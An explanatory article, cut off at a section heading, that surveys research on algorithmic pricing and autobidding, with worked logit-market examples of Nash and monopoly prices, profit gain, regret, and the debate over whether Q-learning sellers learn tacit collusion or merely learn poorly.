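# When pricing and bidding algorithms compete with each other on people's behalf

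## Pricing and bidding algorithms, the games they play, and how outcomes are measured

Algorithmic pricing is the use of software to set prices, usually in response to demand, stock and competitors' prices. Automated bidding is the use of software to set buyers' bids, especially in auctions for advertising space. So many firms now use these tools that many markets have become games between algorithms, in which one seller's software reacts to another's prices and triggers a further reaction. In computer simulations, some of these games end with prices close to those of a monopoly and others with ordinary competitive prices. Economists, computer scientists and competition lawyers disagree about why, and about how far these results apply to real shops and their customers.

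The *user* is the person or firm with something at stake. The *agent* is the algorithm that plays on the user's behalf.

### Who delegates what

Users vary widely in how much of the decision they delegate to an algorithm. The OECD's *Algorithmic pricing and competition in G7 jurisdictions* (2025), a background note for competition authorities, describes the fullest delegation, in which software combines data on prices, sales volumes, stock and customers' responsiveness. The software also forecasts demand, allows for how competitors might respond, and then posts the price that best serves the firm's goal, all in close to real time.

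Most online sellers use much cruder tools called *repricers*, which are sets of if-then rules that the seller fills in on a dashboard. Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026), in *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, built a simplified copy of a commercial repricer. The seller chooses a starting price, one rule for when their offer holds the "Buy Box" (the slot where a platform such as Amazon displays the winning offer) and another for when a rival's offer holds it. For example, a rule can be "Undercut the other price by one". Even these few options allow 67,068 distinct strategies. According to Hillenbrand and colleagues, rule-based tools remain far more common in e-commerce than tools that learn. The paper also cites a 2017 European Commission finding that most online firms tracked competitors' prices and that two-thirds of those firms used pricing software.

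*Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) gives a newer figure. It counts a seller as an algorithm user if the correlation between the seller's prices and competitors' prices is above 0.3. On average across product keywords, 31% of sellers meet that test. Because the test infers algorithm use from pricing behaviour, it would include a shopkeeper who copies rivals by hand and miss a program that ignores rivals.

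Simple rules also dominate at Swedish fuel stations. Friberg (2025), in *Pricing Algorithms*, had records of which station used which algorithm from 2021 to 2023. Three of the four major chains ran rule-based programs from outside suppliers, and only a handful of stations used AI. Landlords can buy a different kind of product, a third-party engine that calculates the best rent from large outside datasets. When competing landlords subscribe to the same engine, it raises the question of whether they have an unlawful agreement, and American courts have begun to hear cases about shared pricing software.

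Large companies are moving towards AI for pricing. *Who Uses AI for Pricing?* (Adams, Liu and Miller, 2026), a Kansas City Fed bulletin, examined nearly all public job postings in the United States and found that the AI share of pricing jobs rose more than tenfold between 2010 and 2024. But the share could still be small if it started very low, and data on whom firms want to hire don't show what their software does.

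Advertisers have probably delegated the most. A single campaign can involve a separate auction for every search term and every page view, which is too many to manage by hand, so the platforms offer *autobidders*. *Revenue Guarantees in Autobidding Platforms* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the advertiser states goals, dates and a budget, and the platform bids for them, commonly by multiplying all of the advertiser's valuations by the same number between 0 and 1. The company that runs the auction therefore also supplies the agent that represents the advertiser in it. Google's *Demystifying automation* reports that over 80% of Google's advertisers used automated bidding, based on internal data from spring 2021. Many of these agents do not maximise profit. *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (2026) describes advertisers who fix a budget beforehand and want as much exposure as it will buy,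 sometimes with a minimum value per dollar.

The newest agents run on language models. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) notes that software vendors now supply designs for merchant agents that connect to the catalogue and stock system and prepare price changes for a person to approve. Merchants do not seem eager to drop the approval step. *Merchants Put AI to Work Without Handing Over the Customer* (PYMNTS, 2026), a trade-press report, says they invest in AI agents to build demand while keeping control of pricing and payments.

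### Why a learning rival changes the problem

If a shop has no competitors and demand is steady, its software can find the best price by trying each one often enough and recording the profit. One method for doing this, *Q-learning*, keeps a table of the estimated long-run value of each action in each situation and updates one entry at a time. It has been proven to work under suitable conditions.

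With a second learner in the market, the proof no longer applies. The profit from a given price depends on what the rival charges, and the rival is still experimenting. The rival also learns partly from the first seller's experiments. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) concede in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, the simulation study at the centre of the current debate, that nothing guarantees in advance that such learners will reach a stable outcome, let alone that each will end up playing well against the other. One has to run them to find out. Autobidders raise the same difficulty. *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* recounts an earlier finding that even simple autobidders can cycle without ever settling.

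### The games

The benchmarks for measuring outcomes come from game theory. The *stage game* is one round of pricing or bidding. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. The *competitive price* is the price in the Nash equilibrium of the stage game, and a *supracompetitive* price is any price above it, whatever caused it.

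Most of the research uses *Bertrand competition*, in which sellers choose prices. Suppose first that two sellers offer identical goods, that each unit costs them 1, and that both charge 1.50. They split the customers. If one of them cuts to 1.49, every customer moves over and the cutter's profit nearly doubles. The same temptation exists at 1.49, and at every price below it, until the price reaches cost. Two sellers are thus enough to wipe out all profit, a result so far from ordinary experience that economists call it the Bertrand paradox. (If one seller has lower costs, that seller takes the market by charging at or just below the other's cost.)

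When the goods differ, a small price cut wins some of a rival's customers but not all. Each seller then has a little market power, and the competitive price is above cost.

In *Cournot competition*, firms choose quantities and the market sets the price. Suppose production costs nothing and the price equals 1 minus total output. In equilibrium, two firms each produce one third, and the price is one third. A monopolist would produce one half and sell it at a price of one half, while Bertrand sellers of an identical good would drive the price to zero. The equilibrium price therefore depends on which game the firms play, even before any algorithm is involved.

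### One market in numbers

Calvano and colleagues ran their simulations in a market with differentiated goods, and den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, took over the same market in order to criticise the results. Demand in it follows the *logit* formula. With two firms, the share of customers who buy from firm 1 is

q₁ = exp((a₁ − p₁)/μ) / ( exp((a₁ − p₁)/μ) + exp((a₂ − p₂)/μ) + exp(a₀/μ) )

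where p is a firm's price, a is the quality of its product, μ measures how different the products are, and a₀ stands for the appeal of buying neither. As μ shrinks towards zero the products become perfect substitutes. Firm 1's profit is (p₁ − c) × q₁, with c the cost per unit.

If both firms have quality 2 and cost 1, with μ = 0.25 and a₀ = 0, then in the Nash equilibrium each charges about 1.473, serves 47% of the customers and earns 0.223. Their joint profit is highest when both charge 1.925. Each then serves only 36% of the customers but earns 0.3375, which is 51% more. Customers who still buy pay more, and over a fifth of the original buyers stop buying.

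In a single round, however, either firm can earn more by undercutting 1.925. If firm 1 cuts its price to 1.66 while firm 2 stays at 1.925, the three terms in the denominator are exp(1.36) ≈ 3.90 for firm 1, exp(0.30) ≈ 1.35 for firm 2, and 1 for buying neither. Firm 1 sells 3.90/6.25 ≈ 0.624 and earns 0.66 × 0.624 ≈ 0.412. Firm 2 sells about 0.216 and earns 0.200. No other price would earn firm 1 noticeably more in that round.

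### Playing it again

Real sellers compete again the next day, or the next minute. The whole series of rounds is a *repeated game*, in which firms can base their choices on what happened earlier. Suppose that each firm charges 1.925 as long as the other does, and that after any cut both return to 1.473 permanently. A firm that cuts to 1.66 gains about 0.074 in profit once, then loses about 0.115 in every later round. Let δ be the value today of one unit of profit in the next round. Cutting is unprofitable once δ exceeds roughly 0.39. Calvano and colleagues put the threshold at about 0.40 and set δ to 0.95 in their main simulations. That is well above either threshold, so patient players could sustain monopoly prices.

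This is *tacit collusion* in the economists' strict sense: several firms sustain supracompetitive prices without an agreement, by rewarding high prices and punishing cuts.

The example illustrates the *folk theorem*. If players are patient enough, almost any outcome that gives each of them more than the worst payoff the others could force on them can be an equilibrium of the repeated game. Charging 1.473 for ever is one equilibrium and charging 1.925 is another, as are the prices in between and various lopsided deals in which one firm takes most of the profit. Many equilibria can exist even without infinite patience or exotic strategies. In the market that Hillenbrand and colleagues designed, two sellers of an identical good pick whole-number prices from 2 to 10 and fix their if-then rules before 50 periods of play. A brute-force computation showed that steady play at any of the nine prices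 can be an equilibrium.

The folk theorem thus shows which outcomes can be sustained, but it doesn't predict which one two learning programs will reach. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues call it "an existence theory, not a selection theory". The programs start from more or less arbitrary prices and adjust them by their own update rules, and which of the many equilibria they approach, if any, depends on those rules. Disputes about algorithmic pricing are mostly about which equilibrium the programs will reach.

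### Profit gain

To compare outcomes across markets, researchers put profit on a common scale, the *profit gain*:

Δ = (average profit − Nash profit) / (monopoly profit − Nash profit)

The average is taken across firms after play has settled. Δ is 0 at the stage-game Nash profit and 1 at the joint-monopoly profit. If both firms in the logit market charge 1.80, each sells 0.408 and earns 0.3266, so Δ = (0.3266 − 0.2229)/(0.3375 − 0.2229), or about 0.90.

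Δ can overstate how close prices are to the monopoly level. A price of 1.80 is only 72% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, but Δ is already 0.90 because profit changes slowly near its peak. Δ also uses average profit, which can hide differences between firms. In the round where firm 1 cuts its price to 1.66 and firm 2 stays at 1.925, mean profit is 0.306 and Δ is 0.72, although firm 1 has just taken much of firm 2's business. The list of permitted prices can also raise Δ. Calvano and colleagues gave their algorithms fifteen prices, none of them exactly the competitive price of 1.473, and if two firms both choose the nearest price above it, Δ is already about 0.12. Den Boer and colleagues object that factors unrelated to collusion can raise the measure, which is a fair objection to using Δ as a test for collusion. Δ works as a measure of how much firms earn in a symmetric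 market, but finding out whether rewards and punishments lie behind those earnings requires examining the firms' strategies.

### Regret, and what an algorithm can see

Computer scientists more often judge a learning algorithm by its *regret*: how much more it would have earned by always playing the best single action in hindsight. Write uₜ(a) for the payoff that action a would have brought in round t, and aₜ for the action the algorithm took. After T rounds,

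Regret = maxₐ Σ uₜ(a) − Σ uₜ(aₜ)

where both sums run from round 1 to round T. A *no-regret* algorithm drives regret divided by T to zero.

Take three rounds in the logit market. Firm 2 charges 1.925, then 1.66, then 1.473. Firm 1 can choose among the same three prices, and they would have brought it these profits:

| Firm 1's price | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.473 | 0.368 | 0.297 | 0.223 | 0.888 |
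| 1.66 | 0.412 | 0.292 | 0.196 | 0.900 |
| 1.925 | 0.337 | 0.200 | 0.118 | 0.655 |

Suppose firm 1 charged 1.925, then 1.473, then 1.66. It earned 0.337 + 0.297 + 0.196 = 0.830. It would have earned 0.900 by charging 1.66 in all three rounds, so its regret is 0.070, or about 0.023 per round.

The calculation holds the rival's prices fixed, and that makes regret an awkward measure for a repeated game. Two firms that charge 1.925 for ever are as prosperous as this market allows two equal firms to be. Yet each of them has a regret of about 0.074 in every round, because 1.66 would have beaten 1.925 against a rival who never moved. A real rival might well have moved. An algorithm with low regret is therefore not always the algorithm with the highest profit. (A stricter measure, swap regret, considers replacing every use of one price with another, and much of the case for good learning rests on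 it.)

Algorithms also differ in how much of the table they can fill in. With *bandit feedback*, a name that comes from slot machines, an algorithm sees only the payoff of the action it took. Firm 1 would see only 0.337, 0.297 and 0.196, and would have to charge other prices in actual rounds to learn what they earn. With *full-information feedback*, an algorithm can work out what every action would have earned. A seller who observes the rival's price and knows the demand formula has full information, because it can calculate the payoff of any price it could have charged.

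Many real sellers probably know more than a bandit learner and less than a fully informed one. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*, think bandit feedback is the better model of real platforms, because sellers there seldom know the demand curve or their rivals' strategies. But rivals' prices are often public. Calvano and colleagues point out that Amazon lets sellers look up current and past prices with a simple query.

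### Five views

Researchers have five broad accounts of where prices end up when algorithms compete, and they disagree most about what should happen as the algorithms improve. Calvano and colleagues hold that learning algorithms can learn by trial and error, without communicating, to keep prices high by punishing price cuts. Den Boer and colleagues attribute the high prices seen in simulations largely to slow and faulty learning, and see no immediate reason for alarm. Others expect prices to return to the competitive level when algorithms learn well, meaning that they satisfy a suitably strict no-regret condition. A fourth account is that commitment alone is enough to produce high prices, because once a firm has tied itself to a pricing algorithm, a rival's best response can be to charge a high price, even if neither firm set out to collude. Finally, some researchers study the users, who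 choose an algorithm and what to tell it. These choices form another game, called the *meta-game*, with its own equilibria.

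## The view that learning algorithms teach themselves to collude

Learning programs kept prices up in simulations well before economists began to argue over why. In *Q-learning agents in a Cournot oligopoly model*, Waltman and Kaymak (2008) simulated a Cournot market in which firms used Q-learning to choose their output. The firms generally produced less than in the Nash equilibrium, which raised the price. Waltman's *Computational and Game-Theoretic Approaches for Modeling Bounded Rationality* gives figures for two firms with no memory of earlier rounds, which would together produce 24 units in the Nash equilibrium and 18 as a joint monopoly. After a million rounds, their combined output averaged between 20.8 and 22.8 units, depending on how fast they learned.

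The result was ambiguous because these firms could not remember the last round, so they could not punish a rival for what it did then. Yet their profits were high. At a learning rate of 0.5, their profit gain Δ works out at 0.74 for two firms and 0.83 for six, although collusion ought to get harder as more firms join. Waltman and Kaymak called any joint profit above the Nash level collusive, and they considered it an advantage of Q-learning that it could explain collusion with "no punishment mechanism". An economist could just as well conclude that the programs had failed to learn that each could earn more by producing more.

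Calvano and colleagues designed their 2020 experiment to tell these explanations apart. They argue that the strategies their sellers use to punish price cuts are best replies to each other, or close to it. This matters in practice because a firm would have good reason to keep software that earns near-monopoly profits and leaves little room for improvement, whereas it would soon drop software that missed easy profits.

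### How a Q-learning seller works

The market is the two-firm logit market of the previous section, where the competitive price is 1.473 and the monopoly price is 1.925. Each seller can charge one of 15 evenly spaced prices from 1.43 to 1.97. The *state* is the pair of prices from the previous round, so there are 15 × 15 = 225 possible states. Each seller's table has a row for each state and a column for each price, or 3,375 cells. Each cell holds an estimate of the total discounted profit from charging that price in that state and then choosing the best price in every later round.

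The program starts with no knowledge of demand. In each round it goes to the row for the current state s, picks a price p, earns a profit π and arrives in a new state s′. It then revises the one cell it has just used:

new Q(s, p) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, p) + α × [π + δ × highest value in row s′]

The term in brackets is a new estimate of the choice's value. It adds the profit just earned to the value of the best option in the next row, discounted by δ. The learning rate α sets how far the cell moves towards that estimate. In the representative setting, α is 0.15 and δ is 0.95.

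Suppose that both sellers have been charging 1.78. Each earns 0.323 a round, and carrying on for ever is worth 0.323/0.05 = 6.46. Seller 1 now tries 1.66 and earns 0.352. The cell for charging 1.66 in this state held 6.40. If the rival does not react and both return to 1.78, the highest value in the next row is 6.46. The fresh estimate is then 0.352 + 0.95 × 6.46 = 6.489, and the cell becomes

0.85 × 6.40 + 0.15 × 6.489 = 6.413

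If the rival responds with low prices instead, the highest value in the next row might be only 6.10. The new estimate is then 6.147, and the cell falls to 6.362. Repeating the first update many times would raise the cell to 6.489, above the 6.46 from keeping the price unchanged, and seller 1 would start to undercut. Repeating the second many times would lower it to 6.147, and seller 1 would keep its price. A rival's retaliation enters the table only as a lower value in the next row, and the program has no separate representation of punishment.

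The program can improve its estimate for a price only by charging it, so it must sometimes charge prices that look bad. In round t it picks a price at random with probability exp(−βt), and otherwise it picks the one with the highest value in the row. With β = 4 × 10⁻⁶, every choice is random at first, about 14% are random after 500,000 rounds, and under 2% after a million. Random choices alone update each cell about 20 times on average.

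### Prices, profits and best replies

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting. In each session, the same two sellers play until neither seller's preferred price in any state has changed for 100,000 rounds, and nearly every session reached that point. To check that the results did not depend on one particular choice of parameters, they combined 100 values of α, from 0.025 to 0.25, with 100 values of β. Average Δ was between 0.70 and 0.90 across these combinations. Prices were almost always above the competitive level but rarely as high as a monopolist's.

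In the representative setting, Δ averages 0.85, though the sessions differ a good deal. The two sellers settle on the same constant price in 28% of sessions and on different constant prices in another 37%. In the rest, prices cycle, usually between two combinations.

One test of whether the sellers were optimising is to hold one seller's final strategy fixed and compute the best reply to it. In about half of the sessions, the sellers' strategies are best replies to each other on the path of play, meaning in the states that the sellers actually visit. On average, sellers forgo only 0.2% of their profit by not playing the best reply. Sessions with mutual best replies have an average Δ of 0.854, against 0.849 for all sessions, which suggests that the high profits do not come from mistakes. In states that the sellers reach only after a disturbance, play is seldom fully optimal.

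Δ falls from 0.85 with two firms to 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four. Part of that drop is probably due to poorer learning, since the table grows to about 50,000 cells with three firms and more than 750,000 with four, while the exploration schedule stays the same. With more exploration, three firms get close to 0.75. Cost differences lower Δ less than economists would expect. When one firm's unit cost is a quarter of the other's, Δ is still 0.71, and the less efficient firm gets a disproportionate share of the gain. Random shifts in demand, which the firms cannot see before they set prices, lower Δ to 0.80, or to 0.70 if the shifts are larger.

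The least favourable result comes from the check in which a firm enters and leaves the market at random. Δ drops below 0.60, fewer than 10% of sessions end in mutual best replies, and price cuts are profitable in a sizeable share of cases. Since real markets have entry and exit, this may be the most relevant of the variations. Nearly all of these simulations also pair identical programs. Calvano and colleagues wonder whether different programs would coordinate as easily, and researchers have since studied this question in experiments with language-model sellers.

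### What happens after a price cut

The central evidence for collusion is a forced-deviation test. Once a session has settled, researchers override one seller for a single round so that it charges a lower price, then return control to its program. The other seller follows its learned strategy throughout.

If one of the two sellers at 1.78 is forced to cut its price to 1.66, it earns 0.352 in that round instead of 0.323. In the next round its rival lowers its own price by 13% on average, to about 1.55, and the first seller drops further, to about 1.58, where it earns roughly 0.251. Compared with staying at 1.78, the first seller gains 0.029 in one round, loses 0.072 in the next, and keeps losing smaller amounts while prices climb back. The price war usually ends within five to seven rounds. Overall, the first seller loses 3 to 4% of its discounted profit, and the cut is unprofitable in more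 than 95% of cases.

Calvano and colleagues read this as a *reward-punishment scheme*, and so as tacit collusion in the strict sense. Besides the losses, they point to the size of the rival's response, which is about as large after a small cut as after a big one. When one seller drops only from 1.78 to 1.74, both go to about 1.55 in the next round, far below the initial cut. They argue that a system returning mechanically to its resting point would be unlikely to move further away first. The seller that cut also lowers its price as soon as it regains control, even though the rival's last price was still high, which suggests that its table already reflects the coming price war. Across the parameter grid, settings with harsher responses also have higher profits (the correlation is 0.76).

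The punishment is temporary. In the textbook strategy, the price returns permanently to the competitive level, but Calvano and colleagues never observed this. They think this is because the algorithms explore. With permanent punishment, one seller would sooner or later cut its price at random, and both would then be stuck at low prices for a long time.

Two controls test whether the high prices came simply from poor learning, a doubt that Waltman and Kaymak's result had left open. If they did, they should persist among sellers without memory, who cannot punish, and among sellers who care nothing about future profit, who have no reason to fear punishment. Without memory, Δ was only slightly above the 0.12 or so that the coarse price list can produce by itself. As the sellers became less patient, Δ fell steadily from over 0.80 to 0.16 at δ = 0.35.

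The patience control is imperfect because Δ rises again a little as δ falls further, contrary to theory. The authors suspect that a lower δ also speeds up the updating and so disrupts learning. If so, at least some of the profit gain can arise without any punishment. Memoryless sellers also priced almost competitively here, but not in Waltman and Kaymak's market. The two studies differ in the game, the exploration rule and the starting values of the table, so we can't tell which of these matters.

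The punishment reading is still disputed, and not only by den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel. *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious* (Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues, 2021) replied to a related critique by distinguishing programs that explore at random from those that explore mechanically, and reaffirmed that the random explorers learn genuine collusion. The newest challenge, *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026), repeated the forced price cut on 1,024 pairs of programs. The cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, but a forced price rise set off the same price war, and the best long-run plan against a fixed rival would have raised profit by 17.5% on average. The forced cut therefore shows that one kind of deviation loses money, but doesn't show that no deviation would be profitable.

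### Sellers who take turns

Competing shops rarely change their prices at exactly the same moment. Klein (2018), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, therefore had two Q-learning sellers move alternately, so that each price stands for two rounds. The goods are identical, production costs nothing, and total demand is 1 minus the lower price. The only state a seller sees is the rival's current price, r. If the rival then moves to r′, the bracket in the update rule becomes

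π(p, r) + δ × π(p, r′) + δ² × highest value in row r′

so that the estimate includes profit before and after the rival's reply.

With seven possible prices from 0 to 1, the sellers' joint profit is highest when both charge 0.5 and each earns 0.125 a round. A seller that drops its price to one third takes the whole market and earns 0.222 a round until the rival's turn comes. Klein ran 1,000 simulations of 500,000 rounds each, and 667 ended in a collusive equilibrium, in which each seller's strategy was the best reply to the other's and profits were above the competitive benchmark. In 241 of those, the sellers reached the maximum joint profit. When one seller in these runs was forced to cut its price, further cuts followed that lost it more than it had gained, and the price returned to 0.5 within a few rounds.

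When Klein raised the number of prices to 25, hardly any runs ended in mutual best replies, yet average profit stayed above the benchmark. Most runs settled into *Edgeworth cycles*, in which the sellers undercut each other in small steps until one jumps back to a high price and the process starts again. In each run the same seller always made the costly jump, and the other benefited from it. Klein's results thus support, in a different game, the claim that Q-learning can find punishment strategies. They also show that prices can stay above the competitive level when the sellers' strategies are no longer in equilibrium, so high prices alone are poor evidence of a reward-punishment scheme.

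### Sellers who see only the market price

Punishing a firm for cheating seems to require knowing that it cheated. Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring*, tested a market in which firms often cannot know this. Two firms choose quantities, and the price is 290 minus their total output when demand is weak, or 310 minus their total output when demand is strong, with each equally likely. Each firm bases its output only on the last price. If a firm made 80 units and sees a price of 130, it cannot tell whether its rival made 80 units and demand was weak, or made 100 and demand was strong.

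In 1984, the economists Green and Porter showed how fully rational firms could collude in such a market. The firms start a price war whenever the price falls below a threshold and end it after a set time. The learning programs remember only the last price, so they cannot count the rounds of a price war. Instead, they learned to produce more, on average, the lower the last price was, but not so much that the price could not recover slightly. The slightly higher price then leads to a milder response in the next round, and the price war fades away. Price wars start when a rival overproduces, but also when demand happens to be low.

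Δ still averages 0.76. To work out how much the lack of information costs the firms, the authors compared four versions of the market:

| Average Δ | Steady demand | Random demand |
|---|---|---|
| Firms see each other's output | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Firms see only the price | 0.90 | 0.76 |

Random demand lowers Δ by about 0.04 when firms see each other's output and by about 0.13 when they see only the price. The paper attributes the difference, about 0.09, to imperfect monitoring. With much larger demand shocks the effect grows to about 0.17, but Δ is still 0.72. The 0.90 for firms that see only the price looks odd, since they have less information. One explanation is that their table has only 555 cells, which makes it easier to learn. A regulator who hid rivals' output from pricing software would probably weaken this kind of collusion but not end it.

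### How long the learning takes

Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that the main practical weakness of their result is how slowly the algorithms learn. At the midpoint of their parameter grid, the sellers need 850,000 rounds on average to settle. That would take 97 years at one price change an hour, or about eight years at one every five minutes. They chose a slow algorithm because it is simple and has few parameters to tune, and they present the study as a proof of concept.

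They also give reasons why collusion might arrive sooner. Profits begin to rise long before the sellers settle. In financial markets, millions of rounds can fit into a few days or even hours, although the logit model does not describe such markets. Firms could also train their software in a simulation before using it.

One experiment matched trained sellers with new partners to test whether such training would carry over. Δ fell at once from 0.85 to about 0.20, so most of what a seller had learned was how to coordinate with one particular rival. The new pairs then adapted in less than a tenth of the original time, though they ended with somewhat lower profits. Even so, adapting would take tens of thousands of rounds at real prices, with poor profits at the start.

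Calvano and colleagues also expected that more advanced algorithms would learn faster. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, tested this in the same market with *soft actor-critic* learners, which replace the table with neural networks, so each observation also changes the estimates for nearby prices. These learners could reach collusive prices within about 50,000 rounds, which would still take nearly six years at one price change an hour. Their collusion was also weaker. Δ averaged only about 0.30, and a one-round price cut was unprofitable in just 36% of tests.

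## The view that high prices come from faulty learning

Two sellers may keep charging 1.80 because each punishes the other's price cuts, or because neither has properly tested what a price cut would earn. Den Boer and colleagues argue that the Q-learning simulations do not establish that punishment keeps prices up, and that a sensible firm would have little use for such software. Other researchers have identified specific learning errors that raise prices without punishment.

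### A market with two prices

With fifteen prices, the number of possible strategy pairs has 530 digits, so nobody can check them all. Den Boer and colleagues therefore kept the logit market but allowed only two prices, the competitive price of 1.473 and the monopoly price of 1.925. Two sellers at the high price earn 0.337 each, and two at the low price earn 0.223 each. If only one charges the low price, it earns 0.368 and the other earns 0.118. This is a *prisoner's dilemma* because, in a single round, each seller earns more at the low price whatever the other does, but both earn more if both charge the high price than if both charge the low one.

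A seller that remembers one round needs a rule for each of the four combinations of high and low prices the two sellers could have charged in that round. This gives 16 strategies and 256 pairs. Only three strategies can form an equilibrium, and only when both sellers use the same one. The first always charges the low price. The second, *grim trigger*, charges the high price until either seller cuts its price, then charges the low price forever. The third, *win-stay, lose-shift*, charges the high price after any round in which the two prices matched and the low price otherwise, so after a cut both sellers charge the low price for one round and then return to the high price. Den Boer and colleagues count grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift as collusive because both punish price cuts.

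In 1,000 simulated runs, 41% of pairs settled on win-stay, lose-shift; 2.4% on grim trigger; and 3.6% on permanent low prices. The other 53% or so settled on strategies that were not in equilibrium. Both sellers still charged the high price about 75% of the time, and collusive equilibria can account for at most 43 of those 75 percentage points. Den Boer and colleagues accept that the proportions could differ with fifteen prices.

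Learning is slow in this market partly because the collusive equilibria do not exist at the start. While both sellers choose most prices at random, charging a high price in one round does little to make the rival charge one in the next. Win-stay, lose-shift becomes an equilibrium only when fewer than 29% of choices are random, which took 12,308 rounds. By then most sellers charge the low price whenever they are not exploring, so they discover that high prices are more profitable only if both happen to pick the high price in the same round. The chance of this is about 2% in round 12,308 and below 0.01% by round 40,000. If only one seller has learned to keep its price high, its rival undercuts it, and the high-priced seller earns 0.118 and soon unlearns the strategy. When exploration faded ten times as fast, the share of collusive pairs fell from 46% to 16%.

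### A price war without a collusive equilibrium

Den Boer and colleagues also constructed a pair of strategies that passes the forced-deviation test without being a collusive equilibrium. Both sellers charge the low price after a round in which seller 1 undercut seller 2, and the high price otherwise.

If researchers force seller 1 to cut its price for one round, both sellers charge the low price in the next round and then return to the high one. Seller 1 gains 0.030 and then loses 0.115, so it appears to be punished for the cut. But seller 1 never reacts when seller 2 cuts its price, so seller 2 could charge the low price forever and earn 0.368 a round instead of 0.337. Seller 2 stays at the high price only because its strategy fails to take advantage of this.

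Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found a more general reason to distrust the test in the fifteen-price market. In 914 of their 1,024 trained pairs, play ends up at the same prices, or in the same cycle of prices, from all 225 possible states. Prices in those pairs would recover after any disturbance, whether or not either seller was punishing the other. Even pairs of tables filled with random numbers returned to their earlier prices in 70% of trials, compared with 99% for trained pairs, though the random pairs took about 14 rounds instead of five.

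The same paper reports a test in which trained sellers faced a scripted rival that used grim trigger. Within four rounds, 77% of the sellers had undercut the rival and set off permanently low prices. This is weaker evidence, because the sellers had never met such a rival and what they learn is largely specific to the partner they trained with.

### Profits that arrive too late

Even if the sellers learn to collude, the profits may come too late to matter to them. If profit is the same in every round and the discount factor is δ, the share of total discounted profit earned after round n is δⁿ. At δ = 0.95, the rounds after the 100th account for about 0.6% of the total. Learning took about 850,000 rounds on average at the middle of Calvano and colleagues' parameter grid.

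Den Boer and colleagues put the limit at 165 rounds, after which profits add less than 0.1% to the total. On average, the sellers choose prices at random in more than 164 of those rounds, so the firm's total profit depends almost entirely on what random pricing earns. On the original price list, random pricing earns 0.280 a round, above the competitive 0.223, but only because most of the listed prices are above the competitive price. On a similar list centred on the competitive price, it earns 0.164.

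The strength of this objection depends on how long a round lasts. If prices change every day, a discount factor of 0.95 describes an extremely impatient firm, since an interest rate of 3.7% a year implies a daily factor of 0.9999. At that interest rate, a firm that reprices every five minutes would still have about three quarters of the discounted value ahead of it when learning ended, while a firm that reprices every hour would have only about 3%. However, more patience does not make the punishment account more plausible, because in the two-price market the share of collusive equilibria falls towards zero as δ approaches 1.

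### A simple rule that earns more

A firm also has to consider how its software would perform against a rival that uses a different algorithm. Den Boer and colleagues tested Q-learning against Exp3, a standard bandit algorithm. Exp3 keeps a running score for each price, based on the profits it has brought and corrected for how rarely it was chosen. It then picks prices at random, with much higher odds for higher-scoring prices. Exp3's regret stays below a known limit whatever the rival does.

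The table gives a firm's profit at δ = 0.9999. It uses the same scale as Δ but counts discounted profit from the first round onward, instead of only the profit after play has settled.

| Firm's own algorithm | Rival uses Exp3 | Rival uses Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Exp3 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Q-learning | 0.26 | 0.49 |

Exp3 earns more than Q-learning against either algorithm, so each firm has a reason to switch to it. If both switch, both earn less than if they had both used Q-learning, so the choice of algorithm is also a prisoner's dilemma. At δ = 0.95 the two algorithms earn almost the same, since neither has time to learn much.

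In the version published in *Management Science*, den Boer and colleagues conclude that two firms would probably need an explicit cartel agreement to adopt the same inferior algorithm, with the same settings, at the same time. They do not rule out algorithmic collusion in general. They expect programmers could build an algorithm that colludes effectively, but it would also have to perform well against rivals that compete.

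### Too little exploration

Abada and Lambin attribute "seemingly collusive" prices to sellers that explore too little. A Q-learning seller must try several price cuts in a row, in states it rarely visits, to learn that steady undercutting is profitable. As the sellers make fewer random choices, play returns to the same few states, and the other entries in each seller's table of estimated values keep their starting values or are based on only a few trials. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review of the field, reports that prices in Abada and Lambin's simulations were lower with more firms, and that collusion weakened when exploration was biased towards competition.

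More exploration can also raise prices. In the two-price market, letting exploration fade more slowly raised the share of collusive pairs to about 55%. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso spread the same number of rounds over 200 prices instead of 15, each cell got far fewer trials, and average prices fell from 64% to 23% of the way to the monopoly price. Sellers probably need a fair amount of exploration to find high prices, and much more to find a profitable way of undercutting them.

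Firms may also keep exploration low on purpose, so this apparent flaw in the software could be a sound business decision. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) models a game in which firms choose how much their Q-learners explore, and proves that every Nash equilibrium is collusive.

### Experiments that fall into step

Some sellers cannot punish a rival because they never see its prices. *Collusive Outcomes via Pricing Algorithms* (Hansen, Misra and Pai, 2021) studies two such sellers that both use UCB (*upper confidence bound*). This bandit algorithm scores each price on its past profits, adds a bonus if the price has seldom been tried, and charges the price with the highest score. It makes no random choices, so two copies that receive similar feedback tend to test the same prices at the same time.

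Suppose both sellers in the logit market compare prices of 1.66 and 1.925. If they always test the same price together, neither sees how many customers it could win by undercutting the other. Each earns 0.292 at 1.66 and 0.337 at 1.925, so the higher price looks better. If they test independently, the rival charges 1.66 in half of a seller's trials at each price and 1.925 in the other half. The seller then earns an average of 0.352 at 1.66 and 0.269 at 1.925, so the lower price looks better.

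Hansen and colleagues simulated 500 markets for two million rounds each. Prices clustered around the monopoly level when random swings in demand were small compared with the effect of price. Large swings kept the two sellers' price experiments from moving together, and long-run prices were then statistically indistinguishable from competitive ones. The sellers never saw each other's prices, so hiding rivals' prices from pricing software would not have prevented the high prices.

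### Demand models that leave out the rival

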